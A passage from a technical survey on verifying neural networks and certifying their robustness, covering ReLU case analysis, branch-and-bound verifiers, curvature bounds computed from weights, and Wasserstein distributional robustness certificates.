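The NP-hardness results still stand because they never relied on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't provide a practical attack. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish report, covers a separate refutation by Anthropic, which states in its paper that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Translating a network into 3-SAT can also add so many variables that the faster algorithm doesn't help.

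### Exact answers for ReLU networks

ReLU's corners make gradient ascent unreliable, but they help a method that works through cases. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and maximising it over a box is a linear programme, solvable in polynomial time.

The one-variable example where gradient ascent failed has only two cases. The objective peaks at 0 if the unit is off and at 0.15 if it is on, so comparing the two peaks gives the exact maximum.

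Sälzer and Lange used the same idea to prove that the exact problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they gave no limit on how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are on, then solve the linear programme. The problem therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, however many inputs there are.

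A solver can also handle the states as whole-number variables. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a and returns y, and a is known to lie between −M and M. The conditions

y − s = a, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − k), s ≤ M·k, with k equal to 0 or 1

force y to equal max(0, a). If k is 0, then s is 0 and y equals a. If k is 1, then y is 0 and a is zero or negative. Standard software for mixed-integer programming accepts these conditions directly, though it may still have to try many combinations.

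With N units there are up to 2^N combinations, so practical methods try to avoid checking most of them. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programmes. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, corrects them as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when corrections fail. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex proved, among other things, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

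### Can anyone decide smooth networks exactly?

A smooth activation has no finite set of linear pieces, so this case-by-case method does not apply. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, linked exact verification of networks with such activations to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. He asked whether an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The answer is yes for statements that don't use the exponential function, but the full question was still open in 2023.

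An algorithm for verifying networks built from ReLU, the logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent and ln(1 + max(0, z)) exists if and only if Tarski's question has a positive answer. This equivalence does not include ELU or softplus, but a positive answer would cover them too, because both are defined using the exponential function. For networks that use only ReLU, an algorithm does exist, because trying every combination of ReLU states always finishes.

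This difference matters less in practice than it may seem. Suppose a method keeps dividing the box into smaller pieces and bounding the output over each piece. For a smooth network, it can run forever only if the worst case exactly equals the threshold.

Allowing a small error removes these ties. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) argued that the problem with an error tolerance is NP-complete for a wide range of activations, including smooth ones. Sälzer and Lange found that the hardness proof fails because it treats every negative number as "false", even though adding the same amount to two negative numbers can leave one negative and make the other positive. For softplus, the 3-SAT argument above does prove hardness with an error tolerance, since the two possible answers remain a fixed distance apart.

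### Branching on curves

Most leading verifiers use branch-and-bound. They enclose each activation between two straight lines over the range of inputs it might receive, then pass these bounds through the network. If the resulting bound on the output proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits some unit's range in two and repeats this on each half.

Between −1 and 1, the straight line joining the ends of ReLU's graph is 0.5 too high at zero. The corresponding line for softplus is at most about 0.12 too high, so softplus is easier to enclose over the whole range. If the range is split at zero, ReLU becomes easier to enclose because it is exactly linear on each half and has no error, while the softplus error falls to about 0.03. Each further halving of the range divides the softplus error by about four, but it never reaches zero.

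Where to split is also less obvious for a curve. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extend branch-and-bound to general activations with a framework called GenBaB. It calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. It chooses which unit to split by using the linear bounds to estimate how much each split would help. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won several of the field's annual competitions.

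### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days, now have a limit of 116 seconds each.

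One of the competition's benchmarks uses the hardness construction. It consists of 100 ReLU networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. The correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can show when a verifier is wrong.

There is less evidence on smooth networks. At least five main-track benchmarks, with 607 problems in total, include the logistic function, softmax or trigonometric functions. Even if all 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve were among these 607, it would have solved about two-thirds of the 607. But the overview of the benchmarks lists no network with ELU, softplus, SiLU or GELU, and some of the smooth functions are not activations in the usual sense. In a power-grid benchmark, for instance, the part that makes predictions uses only ReLU, and the smooth functions come from the formulas that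 check those predictions against physical limits.

Exact verification still takes a lot of computation, even for networks trained with it in mind. One benchmark uses six convolutional networks that its proposer trained for certified robustness. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and reached no answer for 5% of the images overall. The highest timeout rate was 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

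Rounding errors also limit how exact these answers are, whatever the activation, because a verifier and the program that runs the network may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

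## How is a network's smoothness bounded from its weights?

The penalised attack is guaranteed to have a single peak when γ exceeds the loss's smoothness constant L. No simple formula gives L exactly for a deep network, but an upper bound is enough, because any γ above the bound also exceeds L. We can compute a bound that holds for every input from only the weights and two constants of the activation.

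### Two constants for each activation

The constants are the largest slope s and the largest curvature c. The table gives full ranges because some of the tighter bounds treat upward and downward curvature separately. It also includes two older activations: the logistic function σ(z), usually called the sigmoid, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1.

| Activation | Slope, lowest to highest | Second derivative, lowest to highest |
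|---|---|---|
| ELU, scale 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Softplus | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| SiLU | −0.10 to 1.10 | −0.04 to 0.5 |
| GELU | −0.13 to 1.13 | −0.11 to 0.80 |
| tanh | 0 to 1 | −0.77 to 0.77 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |

Singla and Feizi (2020) derive the constants for softplus, tanh and sigmoid in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. The second derivative of softplus is σ(1 − σ), which equals ¼ − (½ − σ)², so it never exceeds ¼. The second derivative of tanh is −2t(1 − t²), where t is the output of tanh, and is largest in magnitude at t = ±1/√3. The GELU constant follows in the same way from its second derivative, φ(z)(2 − z²), which peaks at z = 0.

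### Composing two functions

A network is a chain of functions, so the main tool is a rule for two of them. Suppose v acts first and u acts on its output. Let S stand for a bound on a function's slope and C for a bound on how fast that slope changes. By the chain rule, the slope of u(v(x)) is u′(v(x))·v′(x). Between two points x and x′, this product changes by

u′(v(x))·[v′(x) − v′(x′)] + [u′(v(x)) − u′(v(x′))]·v′(x′)

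The part before the plus sign is at most S_u·C_v times the distance from x to x′. In the other part, v(x) and v(x′) are at most S_v times that distance apart, so u′ changes by at most C_u·S_v times the distance, and the factor v′(x′) contributes another S_v. Together:

C for u(v(x)) ≤ S_u·C_v + C_u·S_v²

The square means that stretching the input by a factor of 2 before a curved function quadruples the curvature.

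With many inputs and outputs, the slopes become matrices, and we measure their size by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The argument is otherwise the same. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proves the rule in this matrix form without using second derivatives, so the rule covers ELU.

### The product of the norms times a sum

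Take a network with d weight matrices W₁ to W_d and an activation between each pair. Let nᵢ be the spectral norm of Wᵢ, and let Rᵢ = n₁·n₂·…·nᵢ be the product of the first i norms. If s and c are both 1, as for ELU, Rᵢ bounds the slope of the first i layers. A weight matrix has no curvature of its own, so the curvature starts at C₁ = 0. Each further activation and weight matrix then gives

Cᵢ₊₁ = nᵢ₊₁·(Cᵢ + Rᵢ²)

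The training loss acts as one more curved function after the last matrix. If its slope and curvature in the network's output scores are at most 1, the total is C_d + R_d². Writing out the recursion gives the bound that Farnia and colleagues use:

L ≤ R_d·(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d)

Each term in the sum comes from one curved step. The activation after layer i adds curvature Rᵢ², which the later layers can multiply by at most R_d/Rᵢ, so its term is R_d·Rᵢ. The last term, R_d², comes from the loss.

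If γ is just above this bound, the attack cannot move the input far. At the peak, δ equals the gradient of the loss divided by γ. The gradient's length is at most R_d, so δ's length is at most 1/(R₁ + … + R_d).

| Network | R_d | Sum of the Rᵢ | Bound on L | Longest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of norm 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| 3 layers of norm 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
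| 3 layers of norm 2 | 8 | 14 | 112 | 0.071 |
| 10 layers of norm 2 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 2.1 million | 0.0005 |

In the last row, the perturbation is about an eighth of one grey level in a single pixel of an 8-bit image, which is too small for the guarantee to be of practical use. With norms of 0.5, the guarantee covers much larger changes, but the scores can change by at most an eighth of the distance the input moves. When every norm is 1, the bound equals the number of layers.

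The bound also depends on the order of the layers. Norms of 4, 1 and ¼ give a bound of 9, while the same norms in reverse give 1.5, because the bound squares the norms of layers before an activation but not those of layers after it.

Cross-entropy doesn't quite meet the assumption on the loss, because its slope with respect to the scores approaches √2 when the network gives a wrong class a probability near 1. Its curvature never exceeds ½. The corrected bound is √2·C_d + ½·R_d², which is 3.3 instead of 3 for three layers of norm 1, and about 100 instead of 112 for three layers of norm 2. Farnia and colleagues also require the activation to be zero at zero, which rules out softplus, but calculating L doesn't require this.

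For other activations, s multiplies the slope at each activation and c multiplies each new R². For a loss with slope and curvature 1 and three layers of norm 2, the bound is 76 for softplus, 101 for tanh, 112 for ELU, 122 for SiLU and 151 for GELU. The sigmoid's bound is only 0.83, but this is misleading. The sigmoid reduces slopes by a factor of at least four at every layer, so a sigmoid network needs larger weights to produce the same scores.

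Farnia and colleagues point out that cross-entropy lets the weights grow without limit if training continues, so a bound computed early in training soon becomes invalid. Spectral normalisation, which rescales any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit, keeps the bound fixed.

### Where the bound is loose

The composition rule can give a tight bound. One example is a network with one ELU unit per layer, positive weights and no constant terms. As the input approaches zero from below, the slope and second derivative of every ELU both approach 1, and the curvature of the output approaches C_d. With three weights of 2, C_d is 48.

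In wide layers, by contrast, consecutive matrices may stretch different directions. Suppose W₁ doubles one coordinate and halves another, and W₂ does the opposite. Both matrices have norm 2, so the bound on the slope is 4. But the true slope never exceeds 1, because each coordinate is doubled once and halved once. The units also won't all reach their greatest curvature at the same input.

### Adding up the curvature unit by unit

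Singla and Feizi reduce this waste by starting from an exact formula for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. They study the score gap, meaning the score of the correct label minus that of one chosen wrong label. Its Hessian is a sum over all the hidden units in the network:

Hessian = Σⱼ aⱼ·f″(zⱼ)·bⱼbⱼᵀ

Here zⱼ is the input to unit j, f″(zⱼ) is the activation's second derivative, aⱼ is the derivative of the score gap with respect to the unit's output, and bⱼ is the gradient of zⱼ with respect to the network's input. Each unit therefore curves the score gap only along the direction bⱼ, upward if aⱼ and f″(zⱼ) have the same sign and downward if they have opposite signs.

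In a network with one hidden layer, the weights aⱼ and bⱼ are fixed, and only f″(zⱼ) varies with the input. Setting each f″(zⱼ) to the end of its range that makes its term in the Hessian largest gives a matrix P, and setting each to the other end gives a matrix N. The Hessian lies between N and P for every input, so the largest eigenvalue of P bounds the upward curvature in every direction, and the smallest eigenvalue of N bounds the downward curvature.

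In deeper networks, aⱼ and bⱼ also vary with the input, so Singla and Feizi bound them separately. They bound all the bⱼ in a layer together by the product of spectral norms up to that layer. To bound aⱼ, they replace every later weight with its absolute value, multiply the resulting weight matrices together, and use the largest entry of the product.

A small example separates the three methods. Take one input x, two softplus units and the output

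softplus(2x + b₁) − softplus(2x + b₂)

W₁ has two entries of 2, so its norm is √8, and W₂ has entries 1 and −1, so its norm is √2. The composition rule bounds the curvature by √2 × ¼ × 8, or 2.83. The recursive bound replaces √2 with the largest output weight, 1, and gives 2. The matrix bound gives 1 because softplus never curves downward, so only the unit with the positive weight can curve the output upward. The true maximum is close to 1 when b₁ and b₂ are far apart, and 0 when they are equal, because the units then cancel. None of the three bounds depends on b₁ or b₂.

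For networks with up to three weight matrices, the recursive bound is never worse than the composition rule on the score gap. With four or more, it can be worse, because removing the minus signs from a matrix can increase its norm. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 has norm 1, but without the minus sign its norm is √2. For a layer 1,024 units wide, the norm can increase by up to a factor of 32. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

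### Better constants for each layer

Entesari and colleagues keep the composition rule but improve the numbers that go into it. When the input to a layer moves by some distance, the input to unit i moves by at most that distance times the length of row i of the weight matrix. The slopes of the activations therefore change by at most c times the longest row, and the layer's own curvature is at most

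c × (spectral norm) × (longest row)

instead of c times the spectral norm squared. The saving can be large. A random matrix with 1,024 rows of length 1 and 784 columns has a spectral norm of about 2.14, so this step alone more than halves the layer's curvature bound.

The other improvement concerns the slope of several layers together. An activation whose slope is between 0 and 1 equals z/2 plus a remainder whose slope is between −½ and ½. Splitting the activation this way separates out a purely linear path, along which one can multiply the weight matrices before taking the norm. For two layers, the bound on the slope becomes

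½·‖W₂W₁‖ + ½·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖

In the example where W₂ undoes the stretching of W₁, W₂W₁ leaves every vector unchanged and has norm 1, so the bound on the slope falls from 4 to 2.5. The composition rule squares this slope, so the corresponding factor in the curvature bound falls more, from 16 to 6.25. The bounds improve slightly less for SiLU and GELU, because their remainders have slopes of up to about 0.60 and 0.63.

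Entesari and colleagues obtained larger certified radii with their curvature bound than with Singla and Feizi's on a six-layer MNIST network trained to have low curvature. They used the same certification method for both bounds.

### Convolution, residual connections, normalisation and pooling

A convolution applies one small filter at many positions. It is still a weight matrix, with the filter's entries repeated along its rows, but the matrix is usually too large to write out. Its norm also depends on how far the filter moves at each step. A filter that adds three neighbouring values has norm close to 3 if it moves one position at a time, because on a long constant signal every output is three times the input. If it moves three positions at a time, its windows don't overlap and the norm is √3.

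Farnia and colleagues use power iteration to compute a convolutional layer's norm, for any stride and padding. They start with a random input, apply the convolution and then its transpose, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. The vector turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. The layer can't stretch any vector by more than the norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below, and a strict proof needs a margin for the remaining error.

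Singla and Feizi's recursive bound applies in principle to convolutions written out as full matrices, but Entesari and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation. Their own bound needs only power iteration and the length of the longest row, which is easy to find because the rows repeat.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + G·f(Wx), where G is a second weight matrix. The added x has no curvature, but it raises the slope bound from ‖G‖·‖W‖ to 1 + ‖G‖·‖W‖, which increases the curvature bound for everything that follows. Ten such blocks with ‖G‖·‖W‖ = 0.1 have a combined slope of at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If ‖G‖·‖W‖ is 1, the limit is 1,024. Splitting the activation also tightens the slope bound here. For x − f(x), the simple bound is 2, while the split gives the correct value, ½ + ½ = 1. Entesari and colleagues also train networks from residual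 layers designed to have slopes of at most 1. The curvature bound is then the sum of the layers' curvatures, so it grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's input and divides by a standard deviation. After training, both are fixed numbers, so the step merges into the neighbouring weight matrix and adds no curvature. It can still greatly increase that matrix's norm, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies a row by 10. During training, the mean and standard deviation depend on the other examples in the batch, so the loss on one example also depends on the others, and the calculation does not apply as it stands.

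Max pooling has kinks, so it has no finite curvature constant and the composition rule does not apply. Average pooling is linear, so the rule still applies. A smooth substitute for the maximum of m values is ln(exp(βz₁) + … + exp(βz_m))/β, which has slope at most 1 and curvature at most β/2. It exceeds the true maximum by at most (ln m)/β. With four values and β = 10, the curvature is at most 5 and the error is at most 0.14.

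Self-attention, the layer through which each part of a transformer's input draws on the other parts, is another obstacle. In its simplest form, each input x₁, x₂, … is a single number, and the first output is an average of them all, with weights proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). At the inputs 0, c and −c, the slope of this output with respect to x₁ is 1/3 + 2c²/3, which is 1 at c = 1 and 67 at c = 10. Because the slope grows with c², no finite smoothness constant covers all inputs, even though every part of the formula is smooth. Finite constants exist if the inputs stay within a fixed range.

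Transformers usually rescale each part of the input before attention, which keeps it within such a range. But this rescaling divides each part by its own standard deviation, and its slope can reach 1/√ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.00001, the slope can reach about 316.

### How far the bound is from the truth

Singla and Feizi compared their proved bounds with measured curvature on MNIST networks with 1,024 sigmoid units in each hidden layer. They tested networks trained on worst-case inputs alone and networks whose training also penalised the curvature bound with a weight of 0.01. For each pair of labels, they computed the Hessian of the score gap at the relevant test images and took the largest eigenvalue, then averaged over the pairs. The true maximum must lie between this measured figure and the proved bound.

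| Layers | Measured | Proved | Ratio | Measured, with penalty | Proved, with penalty | Ratio, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 171 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |

Without the penalty, each extra layer multiplies the ratio by about 20. The ratio was even larger for the four-layer tanh network, which had a measured curvature of 914 and a bound of 37 million. With the penalty, the ratio grows slowly and the measured curvature falls. Training with the penalty therefore does more to make the bound useful than any refinement to the formula.

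This difference determines whether anyone can prove that an attack is the worst possible. Singla and Feizi attacked the score gap with a penalty on distance from the clean image, using the bound to choose a penalty strong enough to guarantee a single solution. If that solution is exactly 0.5 from the clean image, it is also the worst perturbation under a hard limit of 0.5, because a better one within the limit would have no larger a distance penalty and so would also be better in the penalised attack. Without the curvature penalty in training, this proof worked for 5% of images on the two-layer network and for none on the deeper ones. With curvature penalty weights of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 for the three depths, it worked for every image.

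### Why measuring is not enough

Measured curvature is far smaller than the bound computed from the weights, but it can't replace that bound because measurements at some inputs give only a lower bound on L. For example, the sharpened softplus with α = 100 has a second derivative of 25 at z = 0 but only about 0.005 at z = ±0.1. Sampling only at z = ±0.1 would underestimate the maximum curvature by a factor of more than 5,000.

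Proving a smoothness bound from measurements of the Hessian would require a limit on how fast the Hessian can change, and a grid fine enough that the Hessian could not exceed the bound between measured points. For ELU, the Hessian jumps, so no such limit exists. For other activations, a limit exists, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixels, as in an exhaustive search for the worst case.

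Measurements can still rule out values of γ. If the loss curves upward at a rate of 87 somewhere, a γ of 50 cannot make the penalised objective strongly concave everywhere. For a network like the four-layer one without the penalty, a γ between the measured value and the proved one may or may not be large enough. With such a γ, gradient ascent may well find the worst case, but it is not guaranteed to.

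### Bounds around one input

A global bound covers inputs that no attack would reach. Entesari and colleagues therefore define an anchored constant, which fixes one of the two points in the definition of L at the clean input x and lets the other vary. Applying the same idea to the slope of tanh shows how much anchoring can lower a bound. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, at zero, but a straight line from its graph at z = 2 to any other point on the graph has a slope of at most 0.582. The composition rule still holds for anchored constants, with the actual slope of the inner function at x replacing one of the two worst-case slopes. On fully connected MNIST networks of several depths, the anchored bounds were well below the global ones on average.

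An anchored constant A limits the error of the tangent plane at x. It does not guarantee that the penalised attack has a single peak, because strong concavity depends on every pair of points, but it does limit where the peaks can be. At any peak, γδ equals the gradient of the loss at x + δ, whose length is at most ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + A‖δ‖. When γ exceeds A, every peak therefore lies within ‖∇ℓ(x)‖/(γ − A) of x. For example, if ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ = 0.5, A = 3 and γ = 5, that distance is 0.25. If the curvature of the loss stays below γ throughout this ball, there can be only one peak, however sharply the loss curves elsewhere.

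Such a local bound is easy to compute in the first hidden layer. Within a ball of radius r around the clean input, the input to a unit moves by at most r times the length of its row of weights. If a softplus unit receives 4 at the clean input and this can change by at most 1, its second derivative is no greater than 0.045, compared with a maximum of 0.25 over all inputs. An ELU unit whose input stays positive throughout the ball contributes no curvature.

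On two-layer sigmoid networks, Singla and Feizi's local bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.58 after ordinary training, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 after training with the curvature penalty. For deeper networks, they tried using the largest slope and second derivative that any unit in any layer could reach within the ball. This did not significantly improve on the global bound. With thousands of units, one near its steepest point and one near its most curved point are enough to bring both constants almost back to their global values.

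## What can be guaranteed about average loss under shifted data?

The data a network receives in use rarely matches its training data exactly, because cameras change, handwriting varies, and attackers may alter some inputs. The penalised attack searches for the worst change to one input at a time, and it also gives a bound on the average loss under every distribution close to the original. This bound holds for any network and any γ, but computing it requires the attack's true maximum, which is why the condition that γ exceeds L matters.

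### The cost of moving data

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest possible average size of the moves when we turn one into the other by moving probability. Let the size of a move from input x to x′ be ½‖x′ − x‖². Suppose one dataset has points at 0 and 4 and another has points at 1 and 3. Moving 0 to 1 and 4 to 3 gives an average of 0.5, while moving 0 to 3 and 4 to 1 gives 4.5, so the distance is 0.5.

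A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. The limit applies only to the average, so an attacker can move some points farther than others. With ten data points and ρ = 0.5, the attacker could move every point by 1, or only one point by 3.16. The attacker can also split a point and move only part of its probability. In their image experiments, Sinha and colleagues give a change of label infinite cost, so only the inputs can move. Their cost is the squared distance without the factor of one half used here, which makes their ρ twice as large for the same ball.

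### From a penalty to a bound

The robust surrogate loss φ_γ(x) is the value of the penalised attack at its maximum. A duality theorem connects it to the Wasserstein ball:

worst average loss within radius ρ = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + average of φ_γ(x) ]

The right side replaces the left side's search over infinitely many distributions with a search over a single number and one penalised attack per data point.

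It takes only a few lines to show that every γ gives a valid upper bound. By definition, φ_γ(x) is at least ℓ(x′) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² for every x′, so

ℓ(x′) ≤ φ_γ(x) + γ·½‖x′ − x‖²

When this is averaged over any plan that moves the data within the budget, the last term is at most γρ, which gives the bound. The bound still holds if γ is chosen poorly, but it is loose.

The bound is exact at radius ρ̂, the average transport cost when the penalised attack moves each x to its best x′. For these points the inequality is an equality, so the average loss on the moved data equals γρ̂ plus the average surrogate. The moved data lie within radius ρ̂, so no smaller bound could hold at that radius.

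The earlier one-variable example shows both facts. It uses the ELU activation as the loss and has a single data point, −0.1. With ρ = 0.125, the attacker can move the point by 0.5.

| γ | Robust surrogate loss | γρ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

At γ = 2, the attack moves the point to 0.4. The cost of this move is exactly 0.125, and the resulting loss of 0.4 equals the bound.

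For larger shifts the best γ is smaller, and it eventually falls below L. At ρ = 2 the worst average loss is 1.9, and γ = 0.5 would give a bound of exactly 1.9. But ELU has L = 1, so gradient ascent has no guarantee at γ = 0.5. At γ = 1 the bound is 2.4, which is valid but loose.

### Where smoothness enters

The argument so far does not depend on smoothness. If ReLU replaces ELU in the example, every number in the table stays the same, because the peaks lie at positive z, where the two functions are equal.

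With ReLU, gradient ascent returns a different number because the search stays at −0.1, as before, and gives a surrogate loss of 0. At γ = 2 the supposed bound is then 0.25, but moving the point to 0.4 is within the budget and gives a loss of 0.4. Trying other values of γ makes the error larger, since the supposed bound is γρ + 0, which approaches 0 as γ does. An attack that stops short of the maximum gives a surrogate loss that is too low, so the resulting bound is too low to certify anything.

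With a smooth loss and γ above L, stopping the maximization early does little harm. The objective is strongly concave at rate γ − L, so its maximum exceeds the current value by at most the squared length of the current gradient divided by 2(γ − L). In the ELU example, one step at γ = 2 reaches z = 0.352, where the objective is 0.1477 and its slope is 0.095. The shortfall is therefore at most 0.0045, and adding it gives a surrogate of 0.1523 and a valid bound of 0.4023, slightly above the true 0.4. In the ReLU example, the slope at the stopping point is exactly zero, so it can't be used to detect the higher peak.

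### Two classes around a circle

Sinha and colleagues' training method, Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), fixes γ in advance and adjusts the weights to lower the average robust surrogate loss. They first tested it on artificial two-dimensional data, drawing inputs from a standard normal distribution and labelling each by whether its distance from the origin was below or above √2. They then removed the inputs at distances between 1.09 and 1.84 to leave a gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining data was in the inner class.

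Sinha and colleagues used tiny networks, with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units and either ReLU or ELU throughout. For each activation, they compared ordinary training, training on one-step gradient attacks, and WRM with γ = 4 on the scale used above. They matched the size of the one-step attacks to the root-mean-square distance that WRM's attack moved the data. At this γ, the penalised objective was strongly concave over the training data for ELU, but this was not guaranteed for ReLU.

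Because the inner class is larger, a boundary further out protects more of the data. With both activations, WRM's boundary was further out than those from ordinary training and one-step attacks. Those two methods produced lopsided boundaries, which leave some directions less protected than others even though the data are the same in every direction. WRM's boundary was symmetrical with ELU but lopsided with ReLU, and Sinha and colleagues attribute the lopsidedness to the lack of a guarantee for ReLU.

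Another possible explanation is that a ReLU network this small can only produce a boundary made of a few straight segments. No training method could have made that boundary circular, whereas ELU units can produce curved boundaries. A ReLU network with enough units to approximate a circle would have been a fairer comparison.

Sinha and colleagues also compared the ELU network's certificate, computed from the training data, with its worst-case loss on test data. They estimated that loss by running the penalised attack on the test points at a range of penalty strengths and recording the average transport cost and average loss at each. The certificate stayed above the test loss and nearly equalled it near ρ̂, where the bound should be tightest in theory.

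### Handwritten digits

The MNIST network had three convolutional layers with ELU and a fully connected output layer. It was trained in five ways: ordinary training, three kinds of training on gradient attacks, and WRM. All five versions reached at least 99% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy barely distinguished them. Under projected gradient attacks with either a Euclidean or a per-pixel limit, the four robust methods all beat ordinary training, and WRM did best. Every version used ELU, so the results support WRM as a training method but do not compare ELU with ReLU.

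They also measured the average transport cost, which reflects how far the penalised attack moved the test images, at each penalty strength. This cost differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was lowest for WRM. A short move means the loss has a small gradient at the point the attack reaches, so the loss is nearly flat around the image.

The certificate again stayed above the worst-case test loss. The strength of this guarantee depends on the check for strong concavity, which succeeded at 98% of the training images. The other 2% can matter because a single image can contribute a lot to the average. If the search underestimated the surrogate loss by 5 at each of these images, the certificate would be 0.1 too low.

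Even for the 98%, the check covered only the images themselves, so it is good evidence, but not proof, that gradient ascent found the true maximum. A bound computed from the weights could prove it, but with four weight matrices of equal norm, that bound is below this experiment's γ of 0.74 only if each norm is at most about 0.73.

In a third experiment, the shift came from changed physics instead of an attacker. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. Sinha and colleagues trained a robust controller by perturbing the simulated states, then tested it and an ordinary controller with a heavier pole, a shorter pole and stronger gravity. With the heavier pole, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With stronger gravity, they lasted 190 and 399. Both controllers were lookup tables with no activation function, so the result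 supports training against shifted data but can't be used to compare ELU with ReLU.

### From the training set to new data

Applied to the training set, duality bounds the average loss under shifted versions of that set, but not under shifted versions of the population the examples came from. Sinha and colleagues extend the bound to the population by adding an error term. For a bounded loss, they prove that, with high probability, the average loss under any shift of the population within radius ρ is at most γρ plus the average surrogate on the training set plus this term. The bound holds for all weights, radii and values of γ at once.

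The error term shrinks with the number of examples n and grows with the complexity of the model. For a network with d weights, it is about √(d/n), ignoring constants. With a million weights and MNIST's 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4.1. Guessing among ten digits at random gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so a bound that large would be useless.

The plotted certificates omit the error term. They held on the test data, but the theorem alone does not guarantee this at the plotted level. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound, which includes the error term, may be too large for security-critical uses.

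Applying duality directly to a test set gives an inequality that needs no error term and does not depend on the number of weights. It also covers an attacker who can move every test input by up to √(2ρ), because the average transport cost of such an attack is at most ρ. The guarantee applies only to those test examples and their assigned labels.

A standard argument extends the guarantee from the test set to the population. If nobody used the test set to choose the weights or γ, the surrogate losses on its examples are independent draws. For a loss between 0 and M and 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality then adds only 0.012·M to the bound at 95% confidence, however large the network is. This removes the statistical objection, but the guarantee still requires finding the true maximum at every test point.

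### Average loss and the number of errors

Users usually care more about how many inputs the network gets wrong than about its average loss. Cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, whenever another label scores as high as the correct one. If the certified average loss is B, the proportion of errors is therefore at most B/0.69. A certified loss of 0.1 limits the error rate to about 14%, while one above 0.69 doesn't limit it.

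A lower certified loss does not always mean fewer errors. If a network with ten labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.11 and splits the rest equally, its answer is right but its loss is 2.2. Another network that gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51 has a loss of only 0.71, even though its answer is wrong.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* that lower worst-case cross-entropy over a Wasserstein ball does not guarantee fewer errors. For any radius, they construct a dataset and two classifiers. One makes no errors anywhere in the ball, while the other has lower worst-case cross-entropy but an error rate that can be arbitrarily close to 100%. The only losses that always rank classifiers by error rate take one value for correct answers and another for errors, with the same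 gap for every label. Such a loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it cannot be smooth.

The construction is extreme, but milder reversals occur in practice. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others under attack, and one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the first network.

### Certificates that need no smoothness

ReLU networks can also have distributional certificates. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs smooths the average loss of any network, and Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, use this to extend Sinha and colleagues' type of certificate to ReLU. A simpler certificate uses only the steepest slope K of the loss:

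worst average loss within radius ρ ≤ average loss + K·√(2ρ)

This bound doesn't require an attack, so it holds even when the worst case for a ReLU network is hard to find. In the one-variable example, the bound for ReLU is 0.5, while the exact value is 0.4. It can be much looser for deep networks, because K is usually the product of all the layers' norms. Smoothness makes it possible to compute the exact worst case at one radius.

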